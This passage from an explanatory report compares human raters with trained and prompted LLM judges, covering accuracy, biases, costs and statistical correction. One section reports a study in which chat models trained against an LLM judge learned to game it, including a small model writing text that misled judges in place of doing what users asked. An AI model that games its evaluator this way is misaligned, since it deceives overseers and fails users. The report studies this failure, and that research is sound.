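Even a correct share of 50% doesn't show whether raters find the answers equally good or whether half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models could not pick out the strongly divided pairs, even when trained on every individual vote. They did better with a model that predicts both an average reward for each answer and how much that reward varies between people. On MultiPref, it ranked a divided pair as more divisive than another pair 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Choices between answers cannot fully determine these two quantities, because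 doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that labels showing whether each answer passes a low and a high quality threshold are enough to determine both.

### Whose preferences does the share represent?

The share of people who prefer an answer depends on who is asked. Suppose that 90% of programmers and 40% of other people prefer answer B. If 30% of users are programmers, 55% of users prefer B. But if 70% of the raters are programmers, an autorater that matches its raters perfectly will predict 75%, which is 20 points too high for the users.

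*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) looked for differences between experts and crowd workers in MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could produce a rate this high even if experts and crowd workers had the same preferences. If 80% of each group preferred the same answer in every pair, the groups would still choose opposite winners on about 11% of the pairs where both were unanimous.

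*Whose Gold?* also reports that switching from crowd to expert labels changed a chatbot's win rate by about two points on average and left the ranking of six chatbots unchanged. Jha estimates that the same shifts would change the order somewhere on a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time. Three prompted open models agreed with the crowd majority four to seven points more often than with the expert majority, for reasons that remain unclear. A developer who reports an autorater's agreement with humans should therefore say who the raters were.

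Vote shares also do not show whether the same people are outvoted each time. If raters split 60/40 on three pairs, the same 40% may have lost every vote, or different people may have lost each one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that infinitely many populations can produce the same shares, so no method can recover the real groups from shares alone. The paper proposes training several reward models and weighting them so that their preferences split roughly as the raters' did. It proves that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted average squared error.

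A simpler approach is to keep each rater's votes under an anonymous identifier, along with relevant background such as programming experience. The developer can then reweight the votes to match the mix of users, or check whether one group is repeatedly outvoted. Neither is possible with a dataset that contains only majority labels.

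## Does training on human ratings beat prompting a stronger model?

A developer with human ratings can either train a model on them or prompt the strongest general-purpose model available and use the ratings only to check its verdicts. Training makes weak models much better judges. Its advantage over prompting a strong model is smaller, depends on the task, and can shrink as chatbots change.

### What training adds to a weak model

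In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, as a judge before and after training it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-3.5 write two answers to each question, then asked the judge to compare them in both orders. Answers from the same model are often nearly equal in quality, so this is a hard test of position bias. Before training, Vicuna gave the same verdict in both orders only 15.0% of the time, and 22.5% of its outputs contained no usable verdict. After training, it had no failed outputs and was consistent 65.0% of the time, the same rate as prompted GPT-4.

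The failed outputs disappeared because the trained version is a classifier that can only output A, B or a tie, so its failure rate would be zero however poor its verdicts were. The gain in consistency is more meaningful, because bad formatting explains little of it. Even when its output contained a verdict, untrained Vicuna was consistent only about 19% of the time.

Trained Vicuna also came close to GPT-4 in agreement with people when ties were left out (85.5% against 87%). With ties included, the gap was wider (56.8% against 66%). GPT-4's consistency rose to 77.5% when Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgements to its prompt, although its agreement with people stayed about the same.

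FLAMe, the autorater trained on human judgements from 102 tasks, provides a larger before-and-after comparison from 2024. Vu and colleagues started from PaLM-2-24B, a Google model with 24 billion parameters, and tested it on RewardBench. FLAMe-RM is FLAMe after 50 more training steps, or 400 examples, on four datasets of comparisons. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
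|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-24B, before training | 62.9 | 89.9 | 61.2 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| FLAMe | 86.0 | 94.7 | 66.2 | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| FLAMe-RM | 87.8 | 92.2 | 75.7 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 85.9 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 88.1 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 92.0 |

Training raised the overall score by 23 points, and nearly 90% of that gain came from safety and reasoning. The reasoning gain probably overstates how much FLAMe learned about judging mathematics. Part of its training data came from PRM800K, a set of solutions to mathematics problems, and RewardBench's mathematics pairs come from the same line of work. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) suspect that such overlap explains why many models score so high on that part of the test.

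### Where FLAMe lost to prompted models

Vu and colleagues report that FLAMe models beat all six prompted models in their main comparison on eight of twelve benchmarks, counting the best of three FLAMe versions on each benchmark. The original FLAMe came first on only five.

FLAMe models did worse than the best prompted model on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (91.4% against 94.6%), literary translation (69.5% against 72.7%) and long answers to questions (74.2% against 77.0%). These tests used at most 256 examples per task, so chance could account for gaps of about three points. FLAMe still did four to six points better on all three than PaLM-2 without training on human ratings, which suggests that the training helped but that FLAMe started from a weaker model. FLAMe also learned mainly from English text and could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, which limits its use for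 other languages and long documents.

Vu and colleagues also ran CoBBLEr, a test of six biases on which lower numbers are better:

| Bias | FLAMe | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Names of the models that wrote them | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Length | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Preference for its own answers | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| A claim that most people prefer one answer | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 0.00 | 0.00 |
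| Average | 0.13 | 0.31 |

FLAMe has a much lower average bias than GPT-4, but the whole difference comes from the effect of model names and a judge's preference for its own answers. On the other four biases, both judges average 0.07. FLAMe was less sensitive to the order of the answers, while GPT-4 ignored claims about what most people prefer. A developer can prevent the bias from model names by leaving them out of the prompt. The GPT-4 figures come from the 2023 study that introduced the test, so they describe an early version of the model.

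### How do trained judges compare with newer models?

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, mostly used new prompts from real users, and a judge has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing gets only 25%. An exception is the "ties" category, which has several correct answers to each question and tests whether a judge ranks all of them above the wrong ones. The best model in their results was Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs, in a version with only 8 billion parameters:

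| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | Claude Opus 4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

A small trained model beat two of the strongest models of its time, which is a good result for training, but nearly two-thirds of its lead over Gemini comes from the "focus" category. This category tests whether a judge can detect off-topic answers, because the bad answers are replies to a slightly altered version of the user's request. Gemini was 12 points better at judging mathematics.

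JudgeBench focuses on that kind of problem. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, producing 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both answers come from the same model, so style is little help in identifying the correct one. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

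| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 33B, trained | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 40.9% |
| Skywork judge trained from Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 52.3% |
| Skywork judge trained from Llama-3.1-70B | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.6% |
| Best reward model (Skywork, 27B) | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 73.1% |
| o3-mini with high reasoning effort, prompted | 80.9% |

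Training improved both Llama models, but prompted models that reason at length before answering did best. JudgeLM did far worse than a prompted GPT-4o on these pairs, though it had beaten GPT-4's reported score on PandaLM's test set.

The scoring rule makes it hard to compare reward models with other judges. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, while a reward model with random scores would be right 50% of the time because its verdict doesn't depend on the order. Part of the reward models' lead over prompted models such as GPT-4o therefore comes from their consistency.

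Training on human preference ratings is unlikely to close the gap with reasoning models. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to solve the questions, it got 54.6% right, close to its 56.6% as a judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6% right when solving and 64.3% when judging. A judge apparently needs much of the ability to solve a problem before it can tell a right solution from a plausible wrong one, and a model does not gain that ability from training on votes for the answers people like. All five reward models in the study were right on only 50% to 55% of the code pairs, while o3-mini with high effort got all 42 right.

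In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that does better on hard questions. They had several large models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, read one another's reasons and revise their verdicts. In one example, two answers both claimed that if five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, 20 shirts take 16 hours. One model preferred the clearer answer, and another pointed out that shirts dry at the same time, so both answers were wrong. The first model became less confident but kept its verdict, and the discussion ended in a tie. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose final verdict matched the human vote, and trained Qwen3-14B to write out the whole discussion by itself. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the verdicts and the discussions.

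The finished judge was right on 74.5% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 65.8% for the best of eight earlier specialised judges. Its score falls to 68.0% if a verdict must be right with the pair shown in both orders. That is below o3-mini's 80.9%, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because Qian and colleagues used an enlarged set of 620 pairs. They did not test o3-mini or any other leading commercial model, and their main results leave out untrained Qwen3-14B, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from training.

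The comparison also includes a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before answering and was not trained as a judge. It beat all eight earlier specialised judges on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, the original RewardBench, it scored less than one point below the best of them.

Some claims that trained judges beat a newer model rest on very small differences. Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that training raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 57.9% to 62.6% on part of RewardBench 2, while GPT-5.2 scored 61.6%. The test had 297 items, so the trained model judged three more correctly than GPT-5.2. Qwen3-235B, another open model, also scored 62.6% before the same training, which lowered its score to 61.3%.

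The training pairs came from the rest of RewardBench 2, which would normally favour the trained model. But this training taught the models to write the preferred answer to a prompt, not to choose between two answers. The judges also averaged only 10% on the "focus" category, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had picked the best of four answers 80.5% of the time in Malik and colleagues' test. Something in the set-up probably lowered all the models' scores. The result is best read as a tie, and Together AI sells the fine-tuning service used in the experiment.

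GPT-5.2 is the newest prompted model in any of these comparisons, and several stronger ones have come out since. On problems where a judge must be able to find the answer itself, these newer models have probably extended the lead o3-mini already had.

### Does the advantage last?

An autorater learns from answers written by particular chatbots, and later chatbots write differently. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects accuracy. They collected solutions to competition-style mathematics problems from nine open models. Four weaker and mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five stronger and mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. They then formed pairs, each with a right and a wrong solution by the same model.

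The researchers trained three open models as judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. They trained each with supervised fine-tuning, with DPO, and with both together, which gave nine combinations. The table shows the range of results:

| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on older models' answers, tested on newer models' answers instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
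| Judge trained on newer answers instead of older ones, tested on newer answers | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Judge trained on newer answers instead of older ones, tested on older answers | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| New answers to questions not in the training data, instead of questions that were | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, and eight of the nine trained on newer answers did worse on older ones. The mismatch between training and test answers therefore seems to matter in both directions. Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, but that alone cannot explain both results.

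Retraining helped in all nine cases, but the gain from supervised fine-tuning alone was never more than two points. Singh and colleagues also took the judges trained with DPO on older answers and trained them further on newer ones. For two of the three models, this worked about as well on newer answers as training from scratch. For the third, it closed about half of the gap.

The loss on new questions occurs partly because the problems have fixed answers. A judge that has seen a problem in training may remember its solution and use it to check later answers. A preference for one necklace over another has no fixed answer to remember, so the drop may be smaller for autoraters trained on human preferences. Singh and colleagues used no human ratings and did not test whether the judges fell behind a stronger prompted model. Still, losses of up to six points matter when a lead is small, such as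 Skywork-Reward-V2's lead of less than five points over Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2.

Earlier evidence suggests that some trained judges also fail to transfer to new tasks. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) argues that training on one task with one fixed prompt turns a judge into a classifier for that task. In the study, Vicuna models trained to write verdicts performed as well as Vicuna models trained to choose from a set of labels. This shows that the ability to write text added little, but it doesn't establish poor transfer, because a classifier could still work on new tasks. JudgeLM's low score on JudgeBench is more direct evidence of poor transfer.

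FLAMe is a counterexample. On eleven benchmarks held out of its training, it beat the PaLM-2 model without that training on nine, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. FLAMe was trained on 102 tasks with different instructions, while JudgeLM was trained on one kind of comparison labelled by GPT-4. The variety of FLAMe's training data probably explains the difference in results, although the two judges also differ in size, starting model and source of labels.

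### What happens when models are trained to please the judge?

A judge that does well on a benchmark can still be a poor training signal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a project that eventually used a prompted Qwen3-235B judge to produce scores for training chat models. Skywork-Reward-V2 did better than that judge on RewardBench 2, but early experiments with Skywork-Reward-V2's scores produced significantly worse chat models. The failure probably was not caused by using a reward model and a chat model from different families, which Malik and colleagues found can hurt results, because both models here came from Llama 3.1.

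Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in a controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard" and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, then used reinforcement learning to train chat models to get high scores from these smaller judges. Finally, they had gpt-oss-120b score the chat models' answers to test whether the answers had also improved by its standard.

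Training raised Qwen3-14B's agreement with the gold standard from 0.42 to 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure, without any written reasoning. Adding criteria written by the gold standard to the untrained model's prompt raised agreement only to 0.61.

That agreement broke down when chat models were trained to maximise the judge's scores. When the judge scored without reasoning first, most chat models eventually came close to its maximum score of 9, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Giving the trained judge the gold standard's criteria raised its agreement to 0.90, but the chat models still learned to exploit it. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human labelers in 2020.

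Chat models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring kept improving by the gold standard's scores too. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to write text that misled judges instead of doing what users asked. This worked on gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the tactic. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the popular benchmark Arena-Hard, where the small model ranked above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing. Prompting a stronger model to judge therefore doesn't reliably prevent this problem.

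Two Qwen3-4B judges' agreement with the gold standard before optimisation gave little indication of how the chat models trained with them would score. One judge was trained on the gold standard's reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, and the other with reinforcement learning only. Their agreement was 0.86 and 0.85, respectively. Chat models trained with the first judge got high scores from the gold standard, while those trained with the second got high scores only from their own judge.

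The gold standard in this experiment was a model, gpt-oss-120b, so the agreement figures show how well the small judges imitated that model. The experiment does not measure how closely any of the judges follow human preferences. It does show the danger of using one model to check another, because the scores looked excellent until people read the answers. A developer who uses an autorater to train a chatbot needs fresh human ratings of the trained chatbot's answers.

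Choosing among finished answers demands less of a judge than training a model does, because no model learns from the judge's mistakes. When FLAMe picked the best of ten programs by CodeGen-16B, an older code model, the share that passed all tests rose from 21.2% to 31.1%. A perfect judge would have reached 46.9%.

### When does training pay?

Training is most useful for small models. On JudgeBench, it added 12.6 points to Llama-3.1-8B's score and 5.1 points to the 70-billion-parameter version's. In Together AI's experiment, it improved the weaker open model and slightly harmed the stronger one. A developer who must use a small model, perhaps because the data cannot leave the company's own computers, therefore has more to gain from training than one who can use the strongest models.

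Training also has an advantage when the criteria are narrow, especially if the right verdict depends on a local convention. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four prompted models 224 high-school students' answers to mathematics problems, along with reference solutions and marking rules. The models gave exactly the same score as an expert at most 38% of the time, while two human graders matched on 82% of a sample of 50. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert 37.7% of the time on students' answers but 67.6% of the time on answers written by models.

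These models are good at high-school mathematics, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the main problem. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini and the expert differed by at least two points. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and Gemini often gave partial credit where the marking rules allowed none. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Examples of graded work could teach a model how strictly to mark, but the study did not test a trained autorater.

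*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) provides a more direct test. It used pairs of answers to test whether models could judge if an answer stays within the supplied documents, and if a model should decline to answer when those documents are not enough. It found that most open models and specialised reward models did only slightly better than chance. They tended to favour short answers and often preferred an attempted answer to a justified refusal. Training with DPO improved results in most categories, and a trained Ministral-8B did best overall.

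That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training. The training data included pairs from the same benchmark, and the researchers tested the untrained open models by the probability they assigned to each answer, not by prompting them for a verdict. A well-prompted model might have done better. The small judge that beat three larger prompted models on six yes/no criteria is stronger evidence for training on narrow tasks, although the larger models were given no labelled examples.

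The answers should also stay much the same over time. A company that uses one chatbot to handle refund requests can expect an autorater to remain useful for longer than a laboratory that compares each new generation of models. Both developers should keep some recent human ratings out of training and use them to compare the autorater with a strong model prompted with a few sample judgements. They should repeat the comparison whenever the chatbot changes substantially.

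For difficult mathematics or code, a strong reasoning model is the better judge unless a program can check the answer directly. Developers with mixed tasks can use both kinds of judge. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* proposes keeping the trained judge's verdicts on the half of items where it is most confident and sending the rest to GPT-4.

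## How much cheaper is an autorater than human raters?

In published estimates, a judgement from a language model costs from about a twelfth to less than a thousandth as much as one from a person. These estimates are for models that are prompted to judge, without being trained for it. A developer who trains an autorater also pays for its training data, so the saving depends on how many judgements the autorater makes.

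### The price of one judgement

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made an early estimate for comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, using prices from 2023. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. The average prompt had 830 tokens, and the judge wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. Running it in both orders therefore cost

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

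or about $0.06. For the human price, they used a Google labelling service that charged about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and the two summaries came to 304 words, or $0.67, about 12 times the price of the machine label.

This estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the model. It also assumes that machine and human labels are equally good. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on labels from Google's PaLM 2 and others on human labels. Those trained on machine labels agreed with held-out human choices between summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. The test favours the human labels because they came from the same dataset. When the researchers used both reward models to train summarisers, people liked the results equally well.

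By November 2026, the price gap was much wider. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of one human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one from a model costs less than $0.01. His example is GPT-4o, which is no longer among the strongest models, and a judge that reasons at length can cost more.

The price per human rating can also understate the cost of usable ratings, because buyers discard some of what they buy. Lambert describes a smaller contract as about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, and expects buyers to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. If a buyer discards a fifth of the ratings bought at $2 each, each usable rating costs $2.50. Because of discarded labels, the crowd labels in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cost $93 per 100 usable examples, more than the $69 per 100 that the researchers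 paid local students.

Prices also vary greatly with the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost about $0.083 with human raters, who were paid £9 an hour, and about $0.001 with GPT-5.2. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a much higher price for specialists, up to $500 an hour for expert cancer doctors, and some of their labelling tasks take several hours.

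For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,069 judgements of legal documents from practising lawyers and valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or $16 per judgement. Much of that time was unpaid, so the total assumes rates of $1,000 an hour for some lawyers and $125 for others. About half of the judgements were comparisons, and the rest were scores against a list of criteria. Comparing took less than half as long as scoring, so if the same mix of lawyers did both, a comparison cost less than about $10.50 and a score more than $21. Comparisons were also more accurate in this study. The researchers had made documents of three quality levels, and comparisons put a pair in the intended order 67% of the time, against 54% for scores.

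### How many judgements does it take to break even?

A developer who trains an autorater pays most of the cost before it judges anything. The developer has to buy ratings, clean and format them, run the training, and buy more ratings to test the result. When the chatbots change, some of this work starts again. Dividing the fixed cost by the saving on each judgement gives the break-even point:

break-even number = fixed cost / (human price − machine price)

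In an invented example, a developer training an autorater pays three raters $2 each to judge each of 10,000 pairs and spends $2,000 on compute, for a fixed cost of $62,000. Judging a new pair costs $6 with three human raters and $0.01 with the autorater, a saving of $5.99. The autorater breaks even after about 10,350 judgements.

It is no accident that this is close to the number of training pairs. If *n* is the number of training pairs, *h* the human price per pair, *m* the machine price and *C* the cost of compute, then

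(nh + C) / (h − m) = n + (C + nm) / (h − m)

In the example, the last term is $2,100 / $5.99, or about 350. If ratings make up most of the fixed cost, the developer breaks even after about as many new judgements as there were training pairs, whether raters charge $2 or $20.

The number of human raters the autorater replaces matters more. If the developer would have asked only one person about each new pair, the autorater saves $1.99 per judgement and breaks even after about 31,000 judgements. Buying ratings of 1,000 pairs for testing, at $6 each, and spending 100 hours of staff time, at $100 an hour, would raise the fixed cost to $78,000. An autorater that replaces three raters would then break even after about 13,000 judgements. If retraining takes 2,000 new pairs and another $2,000 of compute, each round costs $14,000 and needs about 2,300 further judgements to pay for itself. Any human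 ratings that the developer keeps collecting to correct the autorater's errors add to the cost.

Using public ratings can greatly reduce the fixed cost. Vu and colleagues probably needed 165 to 220 hours to prepare FLAMe's data, which would cost $16,500 to $22,000 at the same $100 an hour. Buying 5.3 million human judgements at $1 each would have cost $5.3 million.

### How the format changes the bill

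Suppose that a developer wants to evaluate 20 models on 500 prompts. Each prompt is about 100 tokens long and each answer about 400. A judge that compares answers should see each pair in both orders, while a judge that scores answers separately reads each one once:

| Design | Calculation | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of models | 190 × 500 × 2 | 190,000 | 171 million |
| Each model against one outside baseline | 20 × 500 × 2 | 20,000 | 18 million |
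| A separate score for each answer | 20 × 500 | 10,000 | 5 million |

At $0.01 per call, comparing every pair costs $1,900, and comparing against a baseline costs $200. Scoring each answer separately costs $100 or less because each call includes only one answer. With a reward model, the developer can work out all 190 comparisons by subtracting these scores.

The number of calls also grows fastest when every pair is compared. Doubling the number of models to 40 raises it about fourfold, to 780,000, while the other two designs need only twice as many calls. Xu and colleagues proposed matching a new model with just five opponents of similar strength, which takes 5,000 calls for a twentieth model instead of the 19,000 needed to compare it with all 19 others.

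Comparing every pair of the 20 models means judging 95,000 pairs of answers, about nine times the break-even number in the example. At $6 per pair, human raters would cost $570,000. Most developers would have run a smaller evaluation rather than pay that, so the autorater lets them run a larger one but doesn't save them the full $570,000.

### Falling prices and longer reasoning

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost $0.0004 per question. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after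 two years.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They also found that the cost of running the leading models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A judge of fixed ability therefore gets cheaper, but a developer who always switches to the strongest model may pay more. Both estimates come from models answering benchmark questions, so they are a rough guide to the price of judging.

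Long reasoning can remove much of the saving. At the GPT-4 prices that Lee and colleagues used, a judge that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 61 would have cost $0.29 per comparison. That is still less than half the human price of $0.67, but five times the original estimate.

The extra reasoning is not always worth paying for. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, prompted small Qwen3 models to judge pairs of answers with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where a judge has to check each step. It helped little with safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some failures, the judge's reasoning brought in considerations irrelevant to the question.

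They therefore trained a router to decide, for each item, whether to switch reasoning on, with the goal of maximizing accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. For example, if judging with reasoning costs ten times as much as judging without it, and the budget allows an average of three times the cheaper price per item, the router can use reasoning on 22% of items. Because future items may differ from the training data, training gives extra weight to items on which the router performs badly or costs a lot.

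*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found reasoning more worthwhile. On RewardBench, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters by about ten points and took less than twice the computation. Adding sample judgements to the prompt instead took more than eight times the computation and helped only modestly. These figures count arithmetic operations, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted tokens. Tokens are the better guide to cost for a developer who uses a commercial model, because providers charge by the token.

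None of this changes the break-even point against human raters much. In the invented example, cutting the machine price from $0.01 to $0.001 would let the developer break even only about 15 judgements sooner, and raising it to $0.29 would delay that point by about 500 judgements.

### Is training cheaper than prompting?

Model prices matter much more when the alternative to a trained autorater is a prompted judge. If the prompted judge costs $0.01 per judgement, a trained autorater can save at most $0.01 each time, so recovering the $62,000 would take at least 6.2 million judgements. If the prompted judge reasons at length and costs $0.10, it would take at least 620,000. This comparison slightly favours the prompted judge, because a developer would also need some human ratings to check it.

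A developer who already has suitable ratings only has to recover the $2,000 spent on compute. That takes at least 200,000 judgements if the alternative is the judge that costs $0.01 per judgement, and at least 20,000 if it is the one that costs $0.10. Training a chatbot can quickly exceed both numbers, since a reinforcement learning run that samples eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts needs 800,000 scores.

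A small autorater is very cheap to run. Zhu and colleagues timed JudgeLM on 5,000 pairs, using a machine with eight A100 processors. The last column assumes that each processor costs $2 an hour:

| Version | Time | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, scores only | 3 minutes | $0.0002 |
| 33 billion parameters, scores only | 15 minutes | $0.0008 |
| 7 billion parameters, with explanations | 50 minutes | $0.0027 |

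Judging each pair in both orders would double these figures. They also assume that the processors are always busy. A rented machine costs the same when it is idle, so idle time would raise the figures.

JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanation, so a user who needs only the scores can stop it once they appear. Zhu and colleagues also trained a slower version that explains first. It was no more accurate, agreeing with GPT-4 on 75.5% of pairs, compared with 75.9% for the version that scores first.

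Lambert concludes that developers generally don't need to train their own judge unless the task involves a lot of private information. On price alone, that seems right for most evaluations. The main exceptions are when a developer needs hundreds of thousands of judgements and already has human ratings to train on, or when the criteria are so narrow that prompted models apply them badly.

### Speed and repeatability

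People take much longer than three minutes to judge 5,000 examples. Annotators in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* needed one to two hours per 100 examples. At that rate, one person working eight hours a day would need 6 to 13 days for 5,000. Comparing long answers would probably take longer than classifying a pronoun. Using more annotators would be faster, but the developer would have to recruit and train them.

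*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) measured a smaller advantage. A prompted GPT-4o judge worked about 15 times faster than human annotators when both checked 522 summaries of customer-support cases against three yes/no criteria. The judge also matched an expert's labels better than the majority of three human passes did on almost every measure.

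A developer who keeps the weights of a trained autorater can also repeat an evaluation a year later with the same judge. The provider of a commercial model may change or withdraw it, and the developer then cannot tell whether a chatbot's score rose because the chatbot improved or because the judge changed. Zhu and colleagues give repeatability and data privacy as reasons to use a local judge. A developer can get both advantages without paying for training by prompting an open model and keeping a copy of its weights.

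## How many human ratings are still needed?

If a developer stopped collecting human ratings and used a cheap autorater to judge a million pairs, the win rate would be very precise but could still be wrong, because judging more pairs does not correct the autorater's errors.

Suppose that people prefer a new chatbot to an old one on 60% of prompts, and that the autorater gets 20% of pairs wrong, whichever chatbot people preferred. It then recognises 80% of the new chatbot's wins and counts 20% of its losses as wins:

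measured win rate = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

With 100 verdicts, chance typically shifts the result by five points, so nobody would notice the bias. With 10,000 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 57% and excludes the true figure. More verdicts would narrow the interval further without correcting the bias.

Like random rater errors, errors as even as these shrink the gaps between chatbots but keep their order. Uneven errors can reverse it. Suppose that an autorater favours long answers, and two chatbots compete against the same opponent:

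| | Brief chatbot | Wordy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 60% | 50% |
| Share of its wins that the autorater misses | 30% | 10% |
| Share of its losses that the autorater counts as wins | 10% | 30% |
| Measured win rate | 46% | 60% |
| Autorater's agreement with people | 78% | 80% |

An autorater can rank the worse of two chatbots first even if it agrees with people about equally often on both. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that an autorater with an agreement rate of *r* can overestimate or underestimate a chatbot's win rate by up to 1 − *r*. At 85% agreement, the error can reach 15 points for each chatbot, so their true win rates would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee the right order.

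That is the worst case, but real judges also distort rankings. Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using Llama 3 70B's answers, which are 79% correct, as the answer key. This changed the ranking considerably, whereas a key that was only 60% correct but had random errors left it almost unchanged. A model's errors are not random, and a better model loses credit when it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong.

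### Correcting the autorater with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small set of human ratings to estimate the autorater's bias and then removes it. Count a verdict as 1 if the new chatbot wins and 0 if it loses. The autorater judges *N* pairs without human ratings, and both people and the autorater judge a further *n* pairs, chosen at random from the same source:

estimate = autorater's average on the N pairs + average of (human − autorater) on the n pairs

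For example, suppose that the autorater gives the new chatbot a win rate of 56% on 10,000 pairs, and that 200 other pairs have both kinds of verdict:

| | Autorater: new chatbot wins | Autorater: old chatbot wins |
|---|---|---|
| People: new chatbot wins | 97 | 25 |
| People: old chatbot wins | 17 | 61 |

On the 200 pairs, people give the new chatbot a win rate of 61% and the autorater gives it 57%. The gap is four points, so the corrected estimate is 56% + 4%, or 60%. The estimate is unbiased however poor the autorater is, because the correction cancels the autorater's bias on average.

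The variance of the estimate shows how much the correction helps:

variance = Var(autorater) / N + Var(human − autorater) / n

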